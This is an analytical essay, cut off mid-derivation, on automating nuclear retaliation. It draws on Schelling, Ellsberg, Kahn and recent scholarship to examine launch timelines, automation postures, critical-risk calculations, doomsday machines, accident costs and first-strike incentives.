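# Automated Nuclear Retaliation and Deterrence: How Adversaries' Perceptions Affect Stability

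## How nuclear retaliation is decided and what can be automated

Nuclear retaliation is the use of nuclear weapons in response to a nuclear attack. In the United States, whose procedures are the most public, only the president can order it, and the president relies on satellites, radars, computers, duty officers and radio links to learn of an attack and send the order. Machines already do much of that work. A state could let them do more, up to automated retaliation, in which sensor readings trigger a nuclear launch with no further human decision. Nobody has ever fired a nuclear weapon that way, although the Soviet Union built a partly automated system, Perimeter, during the Cold War. Strategists disagree about how a rival behaves once it believes that an attack would trigger retaliation that no person has to order.

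### Deterrence and its vocabulary

Deterrence means using a threat to persuade an adversary not to act, as when a country announces that it will respond to any nuclear attack with nuclear weapons. Compellence means using a threat to make an adversary do something or undo something, such as withdraw its troops from a province it has just occupied. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) reports that most scholars think compellence is harder, because a government that complies has visibly given in.

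Both depend on credibility, which is the adversary's estimate of how likely the other side is to carry out its threat. An automated retaliation system therefore adds to credibility only if the adversary has heard of it, and even a rumor of one might add a good deal. Charles de Gaulle doubted the credibility of an American promise when he asked whether the United States would really "trade New York for Paris".

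A first strike is a nuclear attack in which one side tries to destroy the other's forces or command before the other can use them. Counterforce attacks target nuclear forces and their command, and a decapitation attack kills the leadership or cuts its links to the forces. A state has assured retaliation, also called a secure second strike, if it can respond to any first strike by inflicting unacceptable damage. A missile submarine hidden at sea provides this ability because its crew can still fire after every silo and airfield at home has been destroyed.

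Crisis stability is a condition in which neither side gains by using nuclear weapons first, even in a crisis. Two countries with hidden submarines gain nothing by firing first in a dispute, but if they had only bombers parked in the open, each would have a reason to strike before the other did.

"Strategic stability" is a looser term, for which Schwartz and Horowitz distinguish two senses. In the narrow sense, no country has an incentive to attempt a disarming first strike. In the broad sense, nuclear-armed states do not fight each other at all, so a conventional clash between India and Pakistan would be a failure of stability even if neither country were tempted to strike first with nuclear weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) takes a position between these, in which war remains possible but only if someone deliberately chooses it.

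### From detection to launch

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the people, sensors, computers and communications that a state uses to warn of a nuclear attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and order their use. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes the American version as a patchwork that grew over decades. Some estimates put it at 250 separate systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

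Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, published a detailed timetable for a hypothetical case in which Russia fires land-based missiles at the United States and the president retaliates before they arrive (*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, 2019). The timetable counts minutes from the Russian launch.

| Step | Minutes | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1 | An infrared satellite picks up the hot exhaust of a rising missile |
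| Assessment | 4 | Warning teams report their confidence that the threat is real: none, medium or high |
| Conference | 4–10 | If confidence is medium or high, officers alert the president and any advisers they can reach; the head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, briefs the president on the options |
| Confirmation | 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight, and computers update the predicted targets |
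| Decision | 10–17 | The president deliberates, picks a plan and proves his or her identity with a code |
| Order | 18–20 | The Pentagon's war room sends a short coded message to the launch crews |
| Launch | 20–27 | Crews check the codes and unlock the missiles, which leave their silos from minute 22 |
| Impact | 27–30 | The first Russian warheads explode |

The radars work on a different physical principle from the satellites, so a single fault is unlikely to fool both. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) describes this reliance on independent kinds of sensor as a requirement of the American system. The advisers have a limited role. Blair notes that they sometimes fail to join the call in time, and that they only listen unless the president asks for their views. The president needs nobody's agreement, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order, as the Congressional Research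 Service explains. No one can recall a missile after launch.

Blair's timetable gives the president at most seven minutes to decide whether to retaliate. The Congressional Research Service reports estimates of less than ten, and Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, arrives at two or three. Much of the difference is probably due to how long each account allows for confirming that the attack is real. No president has gone through the whole procedure in earnest, so all these figures are reconstructions. Congress asked for a study of ways to lengthen the time, and Chambers, Warden and colleagues carried it out in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*.

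A missile fired from a submarine near the American coast might arrive in about 15 minutes, too soon for Blair's timetable to work. By his figures, after the president chooses, it takes five minutes to launch the first American missile and ten to launch them all. The president would therefore have to choose by minute 10, just as the briefing ends, to launch any missiles before the attack arrives, and by minute 5, before the briefing has begun, to launch all of them. Blair also expects stealthy cruise missiles fired from submarines to reach their targets undetected, which would leave neither people nor machines any warning to act on.

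American submarines can wait to fire because the attacker cannot find them. In Blair's timeline, they start firing at minute 35 to 40, after the Russian warheads have landed. The pressure to launch sooner comes from the silos, which cannot move, and the command system, which might be destroyed before it can pass on an order.

### Postures and a ladder of automation

A state can avoid this time pressure by riding out the attack, which means absorbing it and deciding afterwards. Blair's timetable describes the alternative, launch on warning, in which a state launches after sensors report incoming missiles but before any explode. (Hays uses "launch under attack" for a launch after the first explosions, while Lewis uses it for a launch before the missiles land.) According to Hays, the United States is deliberately vague about its intentions, and its plans include elements of both options. The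 Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War* notes that a president is not obliged to use the option to launch on warning.

*A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision* (Winnefeld, 2019) gives equal weight to two dangers of launch on warning. The president may launch on a false warning, or may hesitate over a true one until it is too late. Winnefeld, an admiral who once headed NORAD, the joint US–Canadian warning command, proposes letting the president give an order that takes effect some hours later. The president could cancel the order if the warning turned out to be false. If the president died in the attack, the crews of the surviving submarines, bombers and land-based missiles would carry it out.

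Predelegation deals with the same danger by giving lower commanders authority in advance to launch under stated conditions, such as losing all contact with the capital. Automated retaliation hands that authority to a machine. The postures can be set out by how much of the decision remains for a person once an attack has begun:

| Posture | What machines do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Riding out | Report the damage and carry orders | The leader decides, with hours or days to think |
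| Launch on warning | Detect, track and predict impacts | The leader decides within minutes |
| Predelegation | Show whether the stated conditions hold | A lower commander decides |
| Automated retaliation, supervised | Launch unless someone intervenes | Someone watches, and may stop it |
| Automated retaliation, unsupervised | Launch | Nothing, beyond having switched the system on |

Predelegation belongs on this ladder because the leader has made the decision beforehand and will not be asked again, but it fits a little oddly since the authority goes to another person. Winnefeld's delayed order is also awkward to place, because a president gives it during the attack but it then proceeds unless someone stops it.

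The ladder also doesn't specify what triggers a launch. A system that fires when radar detects incoming missiles could launch a country's own missiles before their silos are destroyed, but it could also start a war because of a radar fault. A system that waits for nuclear explosions on home soil is much less likely to be triggered by a false alarm, but the silos may be destroyed by then, so it is mainly useful against a decapitation strike. An adversary who hears only that retaliation is "automated" does not know which kind of system it faces.

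Keeping a human in the loop means requiring a person to decide before any weapon is used, which the United States has pledged to do. Riding out, launch on warning and predelegation all meet this requirement, so it leaves open when the decision is made and by whom. The person may also defer to the machine because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) gives an example from the 2003 Iraq War, when crews of the Patriot air-defense system had the final say over firing but trusted an incorrect radar signal and shot down friendly aircraft.

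### Fixed rules and machine learning

The software in such a system can be one of two kinds. The first, a fixed-rule program, follows if/then instructions that engineers wrote by hand, such as raising the alarm if a heat source reaches a set brightness and climbs at a set rate. The same input always gives the same output, so engineers can test the program thoroughly on the cases they have thought of, but it does badly in others. Horowitz and colleagues note that nuclear forces have used programs like this for decades. According to Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, missile warning still depends on such programs, which identify a launch and its path, then pass the result to human operators to validate.

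A machine-learning program instead learns patterns from examples. These patterns can be too complicated for anyone to write down, but users may not be able to tell why the program reached a given answer. Horowitz and colleagues add that an enemy can feed such a program doctored data, causing it to give a wrong answer with high confidence. AI-enabled retaliation is the wider class of arrangements in which machine-learning systems warn, assess, advise or transmit, whether or not a person decides whether to retaliate.

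How much AI states already use in nuclear command depends partly on what counts as AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, found no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into its command system. Mishra and Reiner, writing in the same month, list a number of AI tools already at work in and around nuclear command. But they count rule-based software as AI, and they include aids such as Pathfinder, which combines data from more than 300 sensors for NORAD. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes American early warning as semi-automated, with people still interpreting the data. Agahi also reports that the contractor Northrop Grumman was working in 2024 on machine-learning software that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to weed out false missile tracks.

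There are almost no real nuclear attacks from which a warning algorithm could learn. Horowitz concludes that developers would have to train it on simulated data, which raises the risk of a hidden flaw. Some real data is available because countries regularly launch missiles in tests. Agahi suggests comparing the heat signature of a suspicious launch with those on record, so a program can learn from real data what a missile looks like. But test launches cannot show it what an attack looks like, with many missiles rising at once in the middle of a crisis while an enemy tries to blind the sensors. Developers would have to guess. If they guess wrong, the program will be wrong too, and it could not be fully tested before a war.

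### Always and never

Cortino and Murphy describe the demand on American nuclear command as "always/never". The weapons must always work when the president orders their use, whatever the conditions, and must never go off by accident or without that order. Airborne command posts and duplicate radio links help ensure that the weapons work when ordered. Preventing accidental or unauthorized use depends on safeguards such as electronic locks on the warheads and the rule that two people must act together.

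These aims conflict. Any lock added to prevent unauthorized use may fail to open when a launch is ordered, and any procedure for launching after the president has died might be used while the president is still alive. Horowitz and colleagues cite the political scientist Scott Sagan, who judged it effectively impossible to satisfy both aims. Relying on people doesn't guarantee "never" either. Blair knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one.

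Automating the launch makes retaliation more certain because it no longer requires a living president or a person who might hesitate. It also raises the risk of a mistaken launch, since the decision then depends entirely on the sensors and code being right. Automating the warning may reduce that risk, because software can discard false tracks, provided the operators keep checking it. It therefore matters a good deal which step a state automates, but an adversary may find it hard to tell.

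### What an adversary might do

One prediction is that a rival who believes retaliation is automatic will be more firmly deterred. It could no longer hope to prevent retaliation by killing the other side's leaders or cutting their communications, so it would give up on a first strike. Schwartz and Horowitz call this the optimists' case, though they add that very few scholars want to automate nuclear use.

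Pessimists expect **pressure to strike first**. In a crisis, a rival that fears a launch by malfunction, or thinks it is about to lose its forces to a faster opponent, may decide that waiting is more dangerous than attacking. Shanahan argues that automated launch would increase this pressure if the same state could also track its rival's mobile missiles and submarines. He also thinks the perception that a state is reducing human oversight could be destabilizing, regardless of what the state has built.

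Schwartz and Horowitz develop the prediction of **leverage for an aggressor**, in which a state ties an automated nuclear launch to a demand, for instance that nobody help a neighbor it is invading. The rival believes the threat and backs down. The logic is that of the game of chicken, where two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, only the other can still swerve. "Retaliation" is a loose term for such a launch, since the trigger need not be a nuclear attack.

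All these predictions assume the rival believes a machine will retaliate, but they differ in what else the rival believes. If the rival thinks the machine is reliable and fires only after a nuclear attack, it has strong reason not to attack. If it thinks the machine might fire by mistake, or that a quick strike could disable the machine, holding back looks less safe. If the owner has set the machine to fire in response to something less than a nuclear attack, the rival has to decide whether what it wants to defend is worth the risk.

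## Theory: automatic retaliation as a threat that cannot be withdrawn

The case for automating nuclear retaliation starts from the concern that a rival may doubt a surviving leader would order it, however firmly the government promised it in peacetime. Retaliation cannot undo an attack, and firing back might only bring a second salvo. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968) identifies the same weakness in threats of every kind. Carrying out a threat usually leaves the person who made it worse off, so whoever receives it has some reason to expect a bluff.

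### A game with two moves

A small game makes the doubt precise. An attacker decides whether to attack, and if it does, the victim decides whether to retaliate. The numbers below are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

| Outcome | Attacker | Victim |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0 |
| Attack without retaliation | +10 | −100 |
| Attack with retaliation | −100 | −105 |

The victim's extra loss of 5 covers whatever the retaliation brings on, such as another salvo.

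Solving a game like this starts with the last move. After an attack, the victim gets −100 by doing nothing and −105 by retaliating, so a victim who cares only about these payoffs does nothing. The attacker can predict this, so it expects +10 from attacking and 0 from holding back, and it attacks. A solemn promise to retaliate makes no difference, because it doesn't change the payoffs.

Now suppose the victim has a machine that retaliates after any attack and that nobody can stop. The attacker can no longer attack without retaliation, so it must choose between 0 for holding back and −100 for attacking. It holds back, and the machine never has to fire. The victim ends up with 0 instead of −100 because it can no longer choose whether to retaliate.

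The leaders of a country that has been attacked may not calculate this way. *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare* (Johnson, 2023) cites research on the psychology of revenge to explain why leaders readily commit to retaliation that gains them nothing. An angry president is unlikely to compare a payoff of −100 with one of −105. The more rivals expect such anger, the more they already believe the threat, and the less a machine adds to its credibility.

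Ellsberg came to think retaliation was pointless for a different reason. As 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization, summarizes the argument, nuclear winter from the original attack would starve most people in the attacking country within a year, whether or not anyone fired back. If that is right, the +10 in the table is wrong too, since the attacker would suffer from a large attack even without retaliation. The game as written applies to an attacker who doesn't believe in nuclear winter, or who plans a strike too small to cause one.

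### How likely retaliation has to look

An attacker will rarely be certain either way. Let *r* be its estimate of the chance that the victim retaliates. On average, attacking is then worth

10(1 − *r*) − 100*r* = 10 − 110*r*

and holding back is worth 0. The two are equal when *r* is 10/110, or about 9%. Above that the attacker does better by holding back. Ellsberg called this kind of threshold the critical risk.

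Casselman's *Daniel Ellsberg and the Science of Extortion* explains the idea with a bank robbery that Ellsberg used in a lecture. In New York in 1958, a woman passed a teller a note saying that she would throw acid in his face unless he filled a bag with cash. Suppose the damage to the teller is 0 if he refuses and she does nothing, 20 if he pays, and 100 if she throws the acid. He should pay if he thinks the chance of acid is above 20/100 if he refuses. This threshold is the loss from complying divided by the loss from the punishment, both measured from the best outcome. The nuclear attacker gives up 10 by holding back and stands to lose 110 if the victim retaliates, so the threshold is again 10/110.

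That 9% assumes that holding back leaves the attacker no worse off than before. In a crisis it may not. A government that is losing a conventional war, or expects a coup if it backs down, might value holding back at −50. Attacking is then the better choice as long as 10 − 110*r* is greater than −50, and the critical risk rises to 60/110, or 55%. A 30% chance of retaliation is ample in peacetime and far too little in this crisis, although nobody's weapons have changed. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, lists developments that could make peace look this bad, including losses in a limited war, the defection of allies and uprisings at home. (In that paper, "critical risk" refers to a different probability, the chance that the other side is about to strike first.)

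Automation therefore changes the attacker's choice only if it raises *r* above the threshold. Suppose the attacker thinks there is a 30% chance that a human leader would retaliate. This already exceeds the peacetime threshold of 9%, so a machine makes no difference then. In the crisis, the threshold is 55%. If the attacker puts the chance that a working machine exists at *m*, its estimate of retaliation becomes *m* + 0.3(1 − *m*), which passes 55% once *m* reaches about 35%. The machine can thus deter an attacker who thinks it probably doesn't exist. But a 10% suspicion would raise *r* only to 37%, and the attack would go ahead.

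But Ellsberg also cared about how far the attacker is from the threshold, since estimates may be wrong, circumstances may change and a subordinate may act without orders. In the crisis, a 70% chance of retaliation makes attacking worth −67, only 17 worse than holding back. At 95%, it is 44.5 worse. The attacker does better by holding back in both cases, but the larger gap leaves more room for mistakes, and Ellsberg thought it would make the attacker's government more careful about false alarms and hasty orders.

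### Giving up the choice

Thomas Schelling, an economist whose time at the RAND Corporation overlapped with Ellsberg's, built a general theory on the advantage of having no choice. *The Art of Commitment* begins with the old military practice of burning bridges. If an enemy expects your troops to retreat over a bridge, it keeps advancing. Once you burn the bridge, the enemy has to decide whether to advance against troops who can only fight. A driver who throws out the steering wheel in a game of chicken gains the same advantage.

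Some threats are credible without automation. Schelling draws the line, very roughly, at the national boundary. Nobody doubted that American troops would defend California, but Schelling had heard Frenchmen share de Gaulle's doubt that they would defend France. Automatic retaliation therefore adds most to a threat when people doubt that a human would carry it out, and little when everyone already believes it.

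A government cannot make its response automatic just by announcing that it is. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to defend its position in Berlin, "Our rockets will fly automatically". Schelling remarks that Khrushchev may not have had any such rockets at the time. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy promised a "full retaliatory response" against the Soviet Union if a single nuclear missile flew from Cuba against any country in the Western hemisphere. Schelling thought this statement probably made such a response somewhat more likely, since officials would have read it as policy. But he expected Soviet leaders to assume that an American government would reconsider at the last moment and find a way to give them "one more chance".

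Schelling's remedy is for a government to put itself in a position where it cannot fail to react. Ellsberg's lecture had listed this method, binding oneself irrevocably, along with three others: putting up something of value to forfeit, leaving the victim unsure what would be rational, and appearing (or being) irrational. According to Schelling, some French commentators took this idea far enough to propose a law that would place France's nuclear force beyond civilian control. Even then, the officers in charge could have refused to fire. Pauly and McDermott stress that nuclear use remains a leader's conscious choice, even in the most dangerous crisis; automated retaliation is an attempt to remove that choice.

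### Leaving something to chance

Few leaders would bind themselves to nuclear war over a small stake, and their rivals know it. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980, first published 1960) describes "the threat that leaves something to chance", which can work even when nobody would deliberately carry it out. During a crisis, forces go on alert, people have less time to think, and a false alarm or a rash decision becomes more likely. A state that provokes a crisis therefore runs some risk of nuclear war, even if it is certain that its opponent would never choose one.

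Brinkmanship is the deliberate use of such a risk. Schelling pictures the brink as a curved slope that gets steeper further down, rather than the cliff edge people often imagine, where a climber can stand firmly and decide whether to jump. A climber who steps onto the slope may slip despite trying not to, and will drag down the adversary roped to them. The adversary therefore has a reason to give way even if the climber plainly wants to live.

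In Schelling's purest example, which is imaginary, someone sets down a little black box with a roulette wheel inside. The wheel spins once a day, and if a certain number comes up, the box starts a total war. The wheel keeps spinning until the adversary meets the owner's demands, and the owner cannot stop it. The daily chance of war has to be small, because a box that was certain to start one on the first day would leave the adversary no time to comply. If the chance were 1% a week, an adversary who took ten weeks to comply would have exposed both sides to a total risk of nearly 10%.

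Unlike the black box, automated retaliation has a trigger, and a perfect system would fire only if someone attacked. No real system is perfect, so switching one on also creates a risk like the box's, a small daily chance of an unprovoked launch. Whether this risk helps the owner depends on what the adversary can do about it. Schelling's box stops when the adversary complies, but a permanent retaliation system carries the risk however well the adversary behaves, so the risk gives the adversary no reason to behave better.

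Schelling's logic applies more closely to a system that its owner switches on only during a crisis. Schelling suggests in a footnote that a more automatic mechanism may even be safer, because the enemy has less reason to hold out and test the owner's nerve. Johnson adds that leaders may lose less face by giving way to a machine than by losing a contest of wills. Johnson still thinks the dangers outweigh any bargaining advantage, partly because hackers could disable such a system or trick it into firing.

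History is a poor guide to how large these risks are. Weiner objects in *The Ethics of Choosing Deterrence* that strategists credit the absence of nuclear war to skillful deterrence when luck might explain it as well. Schelling's theory allows for luck too. Surviving one round of Russian roulette teaches a person almost nothing about whether the game is safe, and getting through a crisis teaches a government little more about the risk it took.

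### Kahn's doomsday machine

Herman Kahn, another RAND strategist, took the logic of commitment to its extreme. *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014), a magazine reprint from his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*, describes an imaginary computer wired to enough bombs to destroy the earth. If anyone attacked the United States, the computer would set off the bombs automatically, and nobody could stop it. Kahn disagreed with the common view that any nuclear war would be instant, automatic and total, and he invented the machine to show where that view led.

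The same book lists six qualities a deterrent should have. According to the Hudson Institute, the think tank Kahn helped to found, it should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable. Automated retaliation with an ordinary nuclear arsenal does well on some and badly on others.

| Kahn's requirement | Does automated retaliation meet it? |
|---|---|
| Frightening | Yes, if enough missiles survive the attack; the machine adds nothing to their destructive power |
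| Inexorable | Yes, if nobody can disable or overrule it; this is its main attraction |
| Persuasive | Only if the rival has heard of it and believes that it is switched on |
| Cheap | Probably, since a nuclear state already owns the weapons and many of the sensors |
| Not prone to accidents | Doubtful; a system that waits for nuclear explosions should do better than one that relies on radar |
| Controllable | No, and any control that the owner keeps makes the threat less inexorable |

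Kahn granted that the Doomsday Machine gave deterrence the best chance of working, and supposed that it would keep accidents and miscalculations to a minimum. He rejected it anyway because of what would happen if deterrence failed: "a failure kills too many people and kills them too automatically" (quoted in Quotewise's *Herman Kahn*). He also considered a version that leaders could reliably control, but doubted that any government would spend billions to give a few individuals such power over the world. Automated retaliation with an ordinary arsenal would kill fewer people than Kahn's machine, but it too would leave nobody to make a final decision.

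### A machine that nobody has heard of

Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) borrows Kahn's doomsday machine. In the film, the Soviet Union has built the machine but has not yet announced it when a deranged American general sends bombers to attack. One bomber gets through, and the machine destroys life on earth. Strangelove, the president's scientific adviser, explains that the machine is terrifying because it "rules out human meddling", but that it is useless if nobody knows it exists.

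The two-move game leads to the same conclusion. An attacker that doesn't know about the machine still expects +10 from an attack, so it attacks. The machine then fires, leaving the attacker with −100 and the owner with −105. Without a machine the owner would have had −100, so a secret machine leaves its owner slightly worse off than having none. The Soviet Union nevertheless kept Perimeter secret during the Cold War.

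An announcement might not have saved the world in the film, since the general was mad and the American president could not recall the last bomber. Schelling argued that threats of this sort work only if the other side understands what will happen and can control its own actions. A machine that responds to every attack will also respond to one that the rival's government never ordered.

### What accidents cost the owner

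A state deciding whether to install such a machine has to weigh the attacks it prevents against the wars it might start. Schelling worked out a simple version of this trade-off with a guard dog. Some dogs are more inclined to bite than others, and the more readily a dog bites intruders, the more readily it bites innocent passersby. Let *p* be the chance that it bites an intruder and *ap* the chance that it bites somebody harmless. The dog is worth keeping only if

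1/(1 + *X*) < *p* < 1/(*a*(1 + *Y*))

where *X* is the intruder's loss from a bite, as a multiple of the gain from getting in, and *Y* is the owner's loss from a wrongful bite, as a multiple of the gain from keeping intruders out. The lower limit is the critical risk again. With the attacker's numbers from the two-move game, *X* is 10 and the limit is 1/11, or 9%. If *Y* is also 10 and the dog is half as likely to bite a passerby as an intruder, the upper limit is 18%, and a dog of middling temper will do. If it is equally likely to bite either, the two limits meet and no dog is worth having.

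The same reasoning applies to a launch system over a year. Suppose that without the system, the chance of a nuclear attack is 0.2% a year and an attack would cause the victim a loss of 100. The expected loss is then 0.2 a year. Suppose the system cuts the chance of attack to 0.05% but raises the loss from an attack to 105, because it would retaliate. The expected loss from attacks falls to 0.0525 a year, a reduction of 0.1475.

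Against this the owner must set the chance of an accidental launch, which would also cost 105 if the other side fired back. The machine pays for itself only while

105 × (yearly chance of an accidental launch) < 0.1475

which means a chance below about 0.14% a year, or one accidental launch in roughly 700 years. Because an accident costs about as much as an attack, the limit is close to the number of percentage points by which the machine reduces the chance of attack. Even a machine that prevented every attack could not justify an accident rate above 0.19%.

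The result depends heavily on the starting figures, which nobody knows. If attack was already unlikely, at 0.02% a year, and the machine cut that to 0.005%, the limit would drop to one accident in about 7,000 years. Hellman, who applies the risk analysis used for power plants to nuclear deterrence, argues that even estimates accurate to only one or two orders of magnitude can be useful, because they can show whether a danger is negligible or intolerable. Such estimates may be too rough for this decision, since a tenfold error in the chance of attack is enough to change whether building the machine is worthwhile or reckless.

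The owner would also struggle to prove that the machine was safe enough. To be 95% confident from experience alone that the accident rate is below 0.14% a year, engineers would need to watch the system run for about 2,100 years without a false launch. They could test it faster with simulated attacks and false alarms, but then their confidence would depend on how closely the simulations matched real conditions.

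The calculation also assumes that the rival's behavior changes only by attacking less, but a rival that fears an accidental launch may feel more pressure to strike first. And it counts only the owner's losses, though people in the rival country and in countries downwind would suffer much of the harm from an accident without having had a say in the risk.

### The same machine behind an invasion

An aggressor that ties an automated launch to a demand also has to raise its rival's estimate of the chance of a launch above a critical risk. Suppose a state has just occupied part of a neighbor and announces that any counterattack by the neighbor's allies will set off an automatic nuclear launch. For one of those allies, a successful counterattack might be worth 0, letting the conquest stand might be worth −20, and a counterattack that triggers the launch might be worth −100. These values are the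 same as in the bank teller example, so the critical risk is again 20%. The ally fights if it thinks there is a 10% chance that the aggressor would personally order a suicidal nuclear strike, but gives way if automation raises its estimate of the chance of a launch to 25%.

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, test this prediction in experiments on British politicians and members of the public, with mixed results. They expect automation to make both deterrent and compellent threats more believable, though compellence should be harder than deterrence with or without it.

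Schelling distinguishes two kinds of threat by who has to act. To compel an enemy to leave, a state has to start something that will hurt both sides until the enemy goes. To deter an enemy from advancing, it can simply get in the way and wait. An aggressor can therefore make its task easier by seizing a province first, since it then only has to deter a counterattack. Automated launch suits deterrence well because a sensor can detect a missile or an aircraft crossing a line. A demand that someone withdraw gives the sensors no such event to detect, so the state would have to rely on a deadline or on something like the black box.

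Scholars have long disputed whether nuclear threats can achieve this sort of thing. Schwartz and Horowitz report that the leading skeptics, the political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, used statistical analysis and case studies and found little evidence that nuclear weapons help states with anything beyond self-defense. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that opponents don't believe the threats, because carrying one out would be suicidal against a nuclear-armed country and would do the attacker enormous political damage even against a country without nuclear weapons. Skeptics point to the Kargil War of 1999, when Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir, hoping that its nuclear arsenal would persuade India to accept the change, but India fought back.

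The believers reply that states have ways to make such threats credible. Schelling's brinkmanship is the best known. Others include having a larger arsenal than the opponent, keeping weapons on high alert, staking a leader's reputation on a public promise, and seeming a little mad. All of these still require someone to decide to fire, which is why Schwartz and Horowitz think automation might work where the other methods have had limited success.

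If nuclear blackmail fails because targets disbelieve it, the skeptics' evidence may not apply to automated threats, because it comes from cases in which people decided whether to follow through. That does not make the believers right. The targets may have held out because they cared a great deal about what was at stake, which raises the critical risk, and automation would not change that. It is also hard to judge whether a threat worked. Some count Russia's nuclear alert in February 2022, at the start of its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, as a success because NATO sent no troops, but Weiner counts it as a failure because NATO members sent increasingly advanced weapons.

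Early nuclear strategists also worried about blackmail. According to an article in War on the Rocks, their fears did not come true during the Cold War because the superpowers' leaders were cautious, but the leaders of today's nine nuclear-armed countries may not all be so careful. An automated threat would appeal most to an incautious leader.

### Tied hands, bluffs and off switches

Leaders may be unwilling to automate retaliation. In a 2025 book that Schwartz and Horowitz quote, the political scientist Dan Reiter calls giving a computer the power to carry out a commitment perhaps the most extreme way for a state to tie its hands. He notes that the computer is "untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal". But he argues more broadly that leaders avoid tying their hands because they want to be able to stay out of wars that turn out not to be worth fighting. Schwartz and Horowitz accept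 that many leaders would dislike losing personal control, and that the fear of accidents might also discourage them.

Reiter's argument is a good reason to expect automated threats to be rare, but a weaker reason to expect none at all. A leader might install the system and leave it off until a crisis in which defeat looked worse than the risk of turning it on. If leaders seldom give up control, a rival should also be slow to believe a leader who claims to have done so, particularly over a minor stake.

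The rival also has reason to doubt that the machine is real, because a fake that everyone believes in deters just as well and cannot start a war by accident. If an attack comes anyway, the owner of a fake loses 100, while the owner of a real machine loses 105. With these payoffs, a leader who can fool the rival should always prefer the fake. A rational rival knows this and discounts the announcement, so its doubt about whether the victim would retaliate becomes doubt about whether the victim has installed the machine.

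An off switch brings back the original problem. If the owner has a minute between the attack and the launch to cancel it, canceling yields −100 and letting the machine fire yields −105. The owner therefore cancels, for the same reason that a human leader would not have retaliated. The attacker can foresee this, so supervised automated retaliation is no more credible than an ordinary threat unless the supervisors are likely to be dead, cut off or too slow. That may be the case in a decapitation attack, where the argument for automation is strongest.

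Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a state could make its claim more believable by demonstrating the system, announcing it publicly so that backing down would be embarrassing, or telling the target in private. Each would help somewhat, but a demonstration shows only that the machine works, and the owner could switch it off the next day. A state that let its rival inspect the wiring would also show it how to disable the machine. Schwartz and Horowitz also argue that the target need not be convinced, only see some chance that the machine is real. That is not always enough to deter a single decision-maker, since the 10% suspicion in the earlier example made no difference. The argument is more plausible as a claim about averages, because leaders have different thresholds and a small rise in the estimated chance will deter some of them.

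The remaining objection is that a fixed response cannot be proportionate. Kennedy's warning over Cuba promised a full response to a single missile, even though the administration's policy was to match the response to the provocation and a missile might have been launched without Moscow's order. A human leader could have quietly ignored the promise and ordered a smaller response. A machine with one programmed response would fire the same salvo after one stray warhead as after a thousand. It also could not negotiate, which matters if both sides want to stop after the first exchange.

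Making retaliation certain is dangerous if the owner has misjudged the rival. Schelling compares a threat of certain war with a threat that carries a one-in-twenty chance of it. If the rival goes ahead regardless, perhaps because its leaders have lost control of their own forces, the side that made the smaller threat still has nineteen chances in twenty of escaping a general war, while the owner of an unstoppable machine has none. A fixed response also lets a rival that knows the trigger stay just short of it. If the machine responded only to nuclear explosions, for example, the rival could do a great deal of damage with conventional missiles or sabotage without setting it off.

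An owner could program a range of responses, from a single warhead to the whole arsenal. The sensors would have to detect an attack and correctly identify its size and origin, and the rival would have to know which attacks trigger which responses. Weiner sees a similar difficulty in plans for limited nuclear strikes under human control. A threat of total destruction still works if each side slightly misjudges what the other values, but a finely graded threat depends on the adversary recognizing which threat it faces and interpreting it as intended.

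## Theory: fear of surprise attack, false alarms and the speed of machines

In the commitment argument, a rival attacks because it hopes to gain something. A rival may also attack out of fear, if it expects the other side to strike soon and thinks it will lose less by going first. Automated retaliation can ease or deepen that fear, depending on whether the rival thinks the machine would survive an attack and how often it expects the machine to make mistakes.

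### The burglar downstairs

Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two rational opponents could frighten each other into a war that neither wanted. The version in *The Strategy of Conflict* opens with a homeowner who takes a gun downstairs at night to investigate a noise and finds an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But the burglar may shoot because he thinks the homeowner is about to, or because he thinks the homeowner expects him to shoot. Similarly, if two business partners don't quite trust each other, either may run off with the joint funds for fear that the other will do so first.

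Schelling found that a small risk of attack does not grow with every round of "he thinks we think", as long as both sides calculate coolly and know the risks. His example gives each side 1 for peace, 0.5 for a successful surprise attack, −0.5 for suffering one, and 0 if both attack at once. Each side also has some chance of attacking when it shouldn't, through madness or a mistake. If that chance is 20% for each, holding back is worth 0.64 on average and attacking 0.4, so both hold back and the risk does not grow. This holds until one side's chance rises above 50%. Even slightly above that, the other side does better by attacking, and the unreliable side, which can foresee this, attacks as well, so war becomes certain.

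### The first-strike threshold

A simpler version of the problem shows what sets the threshold. Suppose a state loses 0 if it waits and peace holds, 100 if it waits and the other side attacks, and *k* if it strikes first. Let *r* now stand for its estimate of the chance that the other side will attack. Waiting costs 100*r* on average, so the state does better by striking when

*r* > *k*/100

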